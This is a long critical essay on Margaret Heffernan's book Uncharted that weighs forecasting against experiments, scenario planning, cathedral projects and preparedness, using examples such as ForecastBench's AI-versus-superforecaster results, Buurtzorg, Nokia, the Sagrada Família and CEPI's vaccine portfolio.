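According to the web page for *Uncharted*, no superforecaster envisaged the pandemic or offered a credible path out of it. The first claim seems at odds with an interview in the book, which Heffernan did well before the end of 2019 with the chief executive of the vaccine coalition CEPI. Ritchie's UnHerd review quotes him as saying that the world had "put us on notice" about beta coronaviruses, "because they have pandemic potential". The virus that causes Covid-19 is a beta coronavirus, so he had named the right family of viruses, though he did not claim to know the month a pandemic would begin.

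Forecasting tournaments can miss new dangers because superforecasters answer only the questions they are given. A tournament on elections and interest rates will not identify a new virus, however skilled the entrants. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* treats noticing such a danger before anyone has written a question about it as a separate ability from estimating its probability, and a Brier score measures only the second ability.

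Once the virus was spreading, forecasters had plenty of questions to work on, and their record looks better. Ritchie reports that one superforecaster, Tom Liptay, got better Brier scores than a panel of thirty disease experts when predicting American case and death numbers. Ritchie concludes that the government would have got a clearer idea of the spread from Liptay than from specialists at Harvard and Johns Hopkins.

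That goes further than the result allows. Liptay is one man, and Ritchie picked him out after the scores were in; with enough superforecasters, one was likely to beat the panel. He was also compared with experts' judgments, not with the epidemic models that governments were using. A forecaster estimates how many cases there will be, whereas a modeller tries to work out how many there would be if schools closed and how many if they stayed open. That requires assumptions about how people will behave, and people stay at home when they hear that hospitals are filling up. Liptay's number can help a hospital manager who needs to know how many beds to find next month, but a minister deciding whether to close schools needs the model, despite its shaky assumptions.

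The second charge is half right. No forecaster provided a way out, but finding one was a job for vaccine developers and politicians, who could have learned from a good forecast how long they had.

### Forecasts about AI

AI is a harder test, because it changes quickly and has few precedents. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group Tetlock works with, ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated threats to human survival. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups had four months and good incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. Scoring won't settle the dispute soon, because the long-run questions have decades to go, and if the most pessimistic specialists are right,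 nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

Shorter-range forecasts can be checked sooner, and one of the clearest examples concerns forecasting itself. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of how well AI systems predict real events. Earlier in 2026, its paper *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated the trend in AI systems' scores and projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. It also projected parity in June on questions drawn from statistical series and in August on questions from prediction markets. AI systems matched superforecasters on the statistical questions in May, and one outranked them on the market questions in July. By then the institute could no longer distinguish the overall performance of several systems from that of superforecasters.

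The projection was a little slow, but the result fell well inside its range. In a survey the institute published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says the institute's summary left out most of what the superforecasters said, but the 2028 estimate already looks late.

Extrapolating a trend works for as long as the trend continues, and these forecasts looked less than two years ahead. Over longer periods, people who are right about a technology are often wrong about when it will arrive, a pattern Heffernan would recognise. According to Communications of the ACM, researchers at MIT in the 1960s expected computing sold as a utility, much like today's cloud services, to be common by the 1980s, which was about thirty years too early.

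### AI systems as forecasters

Besides bias, Heffernan has another objection to machine prediction. She told Bryant that in complex systems "AI won't help either because it is based on historical data sets" and so can't detect patterns that haven't emerged yet. ForecastBench is a fair test of that claim because its questions concern events that haven't happened when the systems answer. In its first round, in 2024, expert forecasters clearly beat every model. A later update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better).

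The gap between AI systems and superforecasters has more or less closed. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first among AI systems. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the answers of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the measured one about 41% of the time. The figure for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind was around 15%, which is stronger evidence of a real difference but still not statistically significant by the usual standards.

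Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest, but its critique, *Not So Fast*, makes some good points. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, though teamwork and updating are much of what makes them good. The institute admits that its adjustment for the passing years grows less reliable, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

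Copying is also a problem, because the systems can see the current market price on market questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price they were shown, and none clearly beat it after allowing for luck across so many tests. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat it either, so these results weaken the case for AI on market questions but do little to strengthen the case for human forecasters.

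Good Judgment prefers a Financial Times comparison on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied on market prices in its written reasons. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters kept the chance of a cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s, and the cut came. This is an odd thing to boast about, because the penalty for a 92% forecast would have been only 0.006, while the penalty for a wrong 100% forecast is a full point. At the 2015 seminar, Tetlock called using probabilities of 0 or 1 "in general, an unreasonable thing to do".

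People are still slightly ahead in other tests. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander estimated that the best AI systems score about 31 on a scale based on Metaculus contests, compared with 36 for the top professionals. Reports that AI has passed humans sometimes rest on old questions, whose answers a system may find by searching the web. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such reports, found that none had fully ruled out such leaks or chance. ForecastBench avoids the leaks by using questions about the future, which makes its result stronger. On its questions, the best systems are about as good as superforecasters were in 2024.

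That is hard to reconcile with Heffernan's remark about historical data. Human forecasters also have only the past to go on, and the best of them begin by asking how often similar things have happened before. If relying on historical data ruled out AI systems, it would also rule out the superforecasters she admires.

Heffernan has a stronger case about how much prediction can ever achieve. Astral Codex Ten discusses a 2010 study in which betting markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sport and 6% on film takings. It then offers admittedly rough estimates of how good a forecaster could possibly get. If a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible AI would, on these estimates, give it between 54% and 62% on average. That improvement would be worth a lot to a trader, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

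These results also don't address Heffernan's complaint about software that judges individual people. She told Aubrey that when software helps decide who gets parole, nobody can find out how it made a mistake, so the officials learn nothing from the mistake. ForecastBench, by contrast, publishes its scores, and every question on it eventually gets an answer.

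## Whether experiments, scenarios and preparedness can replace prediction

Even a good forecast leaves most of the uncertainty in place, and people still have to act. Heffernan offers four ways to do so: experiments, scenario planning, cathedral projects and preparedness. She doesn't rule out prediction altogether. She told Morris that she has a rough idea of her next three months, and that she can think a decade ahead if she considers principles rather than details. Her four methods have to cover the time in between, which is the period most companies and governments plan for.

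### Experiments and the Dutch nurses

Heffernan uses "experiment" to mean a small change made to a system to see how it reacts. She distinguishes it from a pilot, which starts with a fixed definition of success and often sets off a power struggle over the result. An experiment is open to any result, and even a failed one teaches people something about their organisation.

Heffernan's main example is home nursing in the Netherlands, where managers used to prescribe visits to the minute, such as nine minutes on Monday and seven on Wednesday. A nurse called Jos de Blok suggested letting the nurses decide what each patient needed, and the company he founded on that idea, Buurtzorg, spread across the country. In her 2019 talk, Heffernan said that patients got better in half the time and that costs fell by 30%. In her 2025 article for Roland Berger, she put the saving at 33%. Both times she attributed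 the figures to de Blok's experiment without citing an outside evaluation.

Outside evaluations have supported Buurtzorg's nursing more than its claimed savings. Ernst & Young's 2009 study counted hours of care, but a patient who receives fewer hours hasn't necessarily recovered sooner. In 2015 the consultants KPMG compared Dutch home-care providers after adjusting for differences between their patients. Buurtzorg's nurses cost more per hour but needed fewer hours, so its home care was cheaper than average. But when KPMG added what the same patients cost in hospitals, nursing homes and doctors' surgeries, the total was about the national average. De Blok had found a better way to run home nursing, and nurses and patients liked it, but it is much more doubtful that he had found a way to cut the cost of looking after sick people by a third.

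Copying Buurtzorg abroad has been slow. The nursing researcher Vari Drennan and colleagues studied an early Buurtzorg-style team in London and reported in 2018 that patients and nurses valued it. But the team belonged to a large health-service organisation whose procedures limited how far the nurses could manage themselves. According to Heffernan, de Blok had met the same obstacle at home when he tried his approach on the fire service and found the service too centralised. She expects such difficulties, and says that each new country has to start with its own experiments because each is slightly different. That is sensible, but it also makes the Dutch result a poor guide to what anyone else will save.

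Another of her experiments shows why a comparison matters. Saracens, a leading English rugby club, took its players on mid-season ski trips and to see social projects in Chicago. Heffernan said they came back with a loyalty to one another that left opponents in awe. Four months after her talk, a disciplinary panel found that Saracens had broken the league's salary cap in three successive seasons, fined the club more than £5 million and docked it 35 points. The trips may have helped the team, but presumably so did the spending above the cap.

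Experiments can still be useful. They work best when a trial is cheap, the result comes quickly and a failure does little harm, as with a nursing rota. But a government can't try out a pandemic or a nuclear war to learn from it.

### Scenario planning at Nokia

For decisions too large to try out, Heffernan recommends scenario planning. The French government, the RAND Corporation and the American military took it up in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. In Heffernan's version, people from different backgrounds gather a lot of evidence, both statistics and softer knowledge such as how a culture works. They use it to describe three or four plausible futures. For each one, they ask what they would later wish they had been doing now. This produces a menu of options, she explained in *Margaret Heffernan on acting in times of uncertainty* (Anderson, 2021).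 Some are too risky for an unlikely future, while others are worth testing with an experiment.

Calling an event "unlikely" is a forecast, and such judgments are hard to avoid. Shell's scenario planning, which nearly everyone in the field cites, also relied on forecasting. Heffernan told Anderson that Shell had imagined a fall in oil prices and was ready when prices fell in 1973. In fact they roughly quadrupled, and Shell's planners had been working on a rise. Pierre Wack, who led the work, began by separating what was still open from what earlier events had already settled. He compared the settled part to heavy rain at the head of the Ganges, which means a flood downstream some days later. That part of the method is forecasting, and Wack did not present it as anything else.

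Nokia is Heffernan's fullest example. In one quarter of early 2008, it shipped 115 million phones while Apple shipped 1.7 million, but within a few years its phone business was collapsing. TED's *Many companies will face crises* (2020), an excerpt from the book, describes how Risto Siilasmaa, who became chairman in 2012, got directors and staff to question everything and work on several possible Nokias at once. Heffernan writes that most companies in a crisis try frantically to produce one perfect plan, which reduces their options just when they need more. Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft, bought the network company Alcatel-Lucent, and ended up as one of the three largest makers of telecommunications equipment.

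In the Mack Institute's *How a Former Tech Giant Got Back On Its Feet*, Siilasmaa compares Nokia's old strategy to a single lit path across a dark landscape, and says scenarios lit up more of the ground. The board never expected a scenario to come true exactly, but events might come close to some of them. The directors asked what they could do that week to make each good scenario more likely. For each bad one, they asked how to make it less likely and what to do if it happened anyway.

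Siilasmaa's method also includes steps that Heffernan leaves out. According to Nordic Business Forum (2020), which hosted a seminar with him, he tells companies to identify which data would show that a scenario is coming, then collect those data to estimate its likelihood. They should drop scenarios that the evidence has ruled out and write new ones. He also suggests giving somebody the job of imagining the worst, because nobody volunteers for it.

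At Nokia, figures helped people let go of a favourite plan, whereas Heffernan fears that putting numbers on scenarios has the opposite effect. Trotsuk quotes her warning from page 159 that "Once quantified, scenarios can become the enemy of thought". People grow attached to a scenario with figures in it, stop noticing evidence against it, and give the figures more authority than they deserve. Quy Huy and Timo Vuori interviewed 120 Nokia managers and directors and found a great deal of quantifying. Their INSEAD Knowledge article *How Nokia Bounced Back (With the Help of the Board)* describes how directors agreed in advance what they would do if phones running Microsoft's Windows went on selling badly. They tied those decisions to performance data so that managers who loved the old strategy couldn't argue against them later. One top manager said he came round to the new strategy because of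 the "crazy amount of groundwork", meaning scenario analysis and number-crunching.

Heffernan is right that a number can stop people thinking, but a vague story without numbers is easier to fudge. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 24 large Australian companies that published climate scenarios. Most gave little detail about their assumptions or what they had changed as a result. The scenarios used such different temperatures and data that investors couldn't compare them, and a company could pick whichever future made it look best.

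Imagining the right future isn't enough either. In 2006, six years before Siilasmaa became chairman, Nokia asked some of its rising managers to list ten things the company was about to miss. First on the list was an iPod with a radio in it, which is more or less an iPhone. Executives set this aside because their market research indicated that few people wanted a touchscreen, and they assumed they could catch up if necessary. The same year, leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected scenarios in which private companies flew people into space, which many of them thought unrealistic. In 2020, SpaceX flew two NASA astronauts to the space station. Chermack and colleagues, who advocate using scenarios, point out that the rejected ones still changed how people at the centre talked and helped lead to partnerships with industry.

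It is hard to say how much of Nokia's recovery came from the scenarios. In *Chance, Strategy and Change*, Aspara, Lamberg and colleagues studied the company's history from 1986 to 2015 and found that chance events and power struggles played a large part in deciding which option survived. Rival groups of executives backed different plans for the company, and a chance event could strengthen one group or end another's plan. Having several options helped when circumstances changed. But the same process might have left Nokia worse off, in which case Heffernan would probably not have written about it.

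Scenarios can also get opponents talking. Civil Service College's *Inviting Possibilities* (2021) highlights Heffernan's account of an exercise in Mexico that put criminals, police and victims of crime in one room. Ireland's citizens' assemblies do something similar without writing scenarios. Randomly chosen members of the public hear experts, argue and make recommendations. This process preceded the votes for same-sex marriage in 2015 and legal abortion in 2018. Heffernan values it because even the losers can see that the procedure was fair. But it doesn't guarantee agreement. In 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of a later assembly, after the government had changed the assembly's wording.

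### Cathedrals that people finished

Heffernan took the term "cathedral project" from the physicist Stephen Hawking. The founders of such a project won't be there when it ends, so they agree on a purpose and some principles, and their successors work out the rest.

The Sagrada Família in Barcelona is Heffernan's literal example of a cathedral project. *Cathedral Projects* reports that the exterior was completed in 2026, 144 years after work began and a century after the death of its architect, Antoni Gaudí, though work remained inside. The builders' own timetable had left some of the sculpture and the grand stairway at the main entrance until the 2030s. Heffernan finds the building garish but admires the persistence behind it. Anarchists burned Gaudí's office in 1936 and smashed his models. Franco allowed no state money, and in the 1940s old women sold cakes and raffle tickets in the street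 to keep the work going. Later, tourists paid for it, and computers made it possible to work out shapes that builders in Gaudí's day could not have built.

But the Sagrada Família is a strange example of working without a plan. Gaudí left detailed drawings and plaster models because he wanted his assistants to follow them, and later architects spent decades piecing together what survived the fire. The final stretch involved very exact planning. The old foundations suited a building 70 metres high and Gaudí wanted 172.5, so engineers cut the thickness of the tower walls from two metres to 300 millimetres. They made the pieces outside the city and rehearsed assembling them. When Heffernan visited in 2017, the project's chief executive was promising completion in 2026. He laughed at the word "sure", but on her account of the exterior, his nine-year forecast proved correct. Nine years is about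 eight times the 400 days she allows the best forecasters.

Her other main example is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. INET describes it as a place where physicists pursue knowledge without hard targets. The standard example of what this freedom can produce is the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented there and which nobody had asked for or foreseen. But theorists had predicted CERN's most famous discovery, the Higgs boson, in 1964. CERN built the Large Hadron Collider largely to look for it and found it in 2012. Predicting a particle from the laws of physics is very different from predicting a share price, but CERN needed a prediction to know what to build.

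Both of Heffernan's examples are projects that survived. The builders of Beauvais cathedral in northern France had as much faith and ambition as anyone, but part of the vault fell in 1284, the tower fell in 1573, and the nave was never built. American physicists began a collider in Texas that would have been much larger than CERN's, but Congress cancelled it in 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent and more than twenty kilometres of tunnel dug. To test whether a grand purpose and flexible methods keep a project alive, someone would have to count the projects that had both and still failed. Heffernan's examples do show that people will work for decades on something with no guaranteed result, which many executives seem to doubt.

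### Ten vaccines for one disease

getAbstract reports that Heffernan also counts CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, as a cathedral project, but it is a better example of preparedness. Governments and charities set it up in 2017 to pay for vaccines that companies had little reason to develop, because nobody would buy them unless an epidemic came. CEPI funds several vaccines for several diseases, knowing that some won't work and that others will be for outbreaks that never happen. It also builds relationships between scientists, officials and manufacturers, who have no time to get to know one another once people are dying.

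Funding many projects that will each probably fail makes sense because at least one is likely to succeed. Suppose that each vaccine candidate has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that ten candidates all fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. A funder who backs all ten should expect nine failures but will probably still get a vaccine. Backing twenty raises the chance of success to about 88%, because each extra candidate adds less than the one before.

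This calculation assumes that the candidates succeed or fail independently. If all ten rely on the same idea and the idea is wrong, they fail together, and the chance of success drops back towards 10%. A funder therefore has to back different methods as well as different companies.

Covid-19 was a fair test of this. CEPI was already funding work at the University of Oxford on a vaccine for MERS, another coronavirus disease, and Oxford used the same kind of carrier virus for its Covid vaccine. In January 2020, less than two weeks after Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome, CEPI announced funding for three vaccine candidates. It later added others, including Oxford's. The University of Queensland dropped its vaccine that December because it caused false positives on HIV tests, and the German company CureVac gave up its first candidate after disappointing trials. The vaccines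 from Moderna, Oxford and Novavax worked.

CEPI got several teams started early, when many governments were still hoping that the virus would stay in China, but it can't take most of the credit for the vaccines. The American government paid far more towards Moderna's vaccine than CEPI did, and Pfizer and BioNTech developed theirs without CEPI's money.

CEPI now aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of scientists identifying a new threat, compared with nearly eleven months for Covid-19. To do this, it funds prototype vaccines against families of viruses. Scientists could then adapt a prototype when a new virus from the same family appears.

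### Choosing what to prepare for

The main difficulty with Heffernan's advice is that CEPI could not have prepared for everything. It chose MERS as one of its first targets from a World Health Organization list of the most worrying diseases, and its chief executive singled out the same family of viruses in a warning to Heffernan that UnHerd quotes. Somebody had judged that these viruses were more likely than others to cause a disaster, which is a forecast even if nobody put a percentage on it.

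How CEPI should divide its vaccine money depends on such judgments. Suppose that it can afford ten candidates and that exactly one of ten diseases will break out. If it funds one candidate for each disease, it has a 10% chance of a vaccine whichever disease comes. If it funds ten candidates for one disease, it has a 65% chance if that disease comes and none if another does. When all ten diseases are equally likely, concentrating the money succeeds only 6.5% of the time, so CEPI should spread it. But once the chance that a particular disease will be the one to break out exceeds about 15%, CEPI does better to fund only vaccines for that disease. It therefore needs to know, at least roughly, whether the chance of a coronavirus outbreak is closer to 10% or 30%.

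J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasting tournaments in *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article. Scenarios cover a wide range of futures but don't show which is becoming more likely. Tournaments give good odds on narrow questions, but somebody has to think of the questions. Under their proposal, planners would write the scenarios first, then work backwards to events that would show within months which scenario was becoming more likely. Forecasters would estimate the probabilities of those events and keep updating them. A health ministry with a bird flu scenario, for example, might ask whether doctors will confirm by June that the virus has spread between people in two countries. If the odds rose from 2% to 15%, the ministry would have a reason to order vaccine before the scenario came true.

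The proposal is quite close to what Siilasmaa did at Nokia, and Heffernan, who praises Tetlock's scored forecasts, has already accepted some of it. She would probably object to how leaders use the forecasts. In her interview with Aviva Investors, she said that every forecast is a probability below 100%, but that people in charge want certainty and lose sight of the real risk. A minister told that a danger has a 2% chance of happening may assume that it won't happen. She could also say that a list of questions is only as good as the scenarios behind it, so a danger that nobody imagined would have no scenario and no questions about it.

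*When Scenario Planning Fails* (Heikkinen, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) found that leaders of Nordic companies thought scenarios worked for foreseeable risks but often failed with shocks like Covid-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The leaders responded partly by widening their scenarios and partly by looking for weak points in their own companies. For example, a company that depends on one factory can find a second supplier without predicting whether a flood, a war or a strike will close the factory.

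Heffernan's case is strongest on general preparation of this kind. She compares it to the way aircraft carry more engines and operating systems than they need, so that one failure doesn't bring them down. Spare hospital beds and cash reserves work the same way. But a hospital still has to decide how many beds to keep empty, which depends on how often it expects to need them.

### Who pays and who can refuse

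Spare beds also cost money, and Trotsuk's question about who would pay for experiments applies to them too. Heffernan describes experiments as a bold way for people to map their own future. Trotsuk also asks who chooses the aims, timing and participants, what happens to people who refuse, and whether some institutions would survive an experiment at all. She writes that the Russian state does not usually invite ordinary people to take part in decisions about experiments that will change their lives.

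Her example is vaccination in Russia, where many people thought the Covid vaccines had not been tested enough and called them a medical and social experiment. The government said it wouldn't make vaccination compulsory by law, but it supported regional authorities who made it a condition of working in some industries. People in those industries could refuse only if they could afford to lose their jobs. The word "experiment" is hopeful for Heffernan, but not for someone in that position.

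The Dutch nurses do much better on this test, since one of them proposed the change and the rest had hated the old system. Nokia's phone staff had less say. The company offered them retraining, money for education and help starting businesses, which was generous for a mass redundancy, but the directors had decided what would happen to the phones. Trotsuk also doubts that leaders in a crisis can always have several plans. Sometimes they have money or time for only one, and sometimes experience of an earlier crisis gives them good reason to prefer one.

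A mostly friendly Mind Tools podcast on *Uncharted* makes a similar complaint about individuals. Heffernan seems to be writing for people who are well off and control their own time, and somebody working two jobs to pay the rent can't easily take a chance on a third. One of her own stories supports this. Nicholas Gold worked in corporate finance at Barings, the London bank that a rogue trader destroyed in 1995. He had always assumed that his job could end the next day, so he lived on his salary and never spent his bonus. When the bank failed, he could think about saving his team instead of worrying about his mortgage. He could prepare this way without predicting the collapse because his salary covered his living expenses and he could save his bonus.
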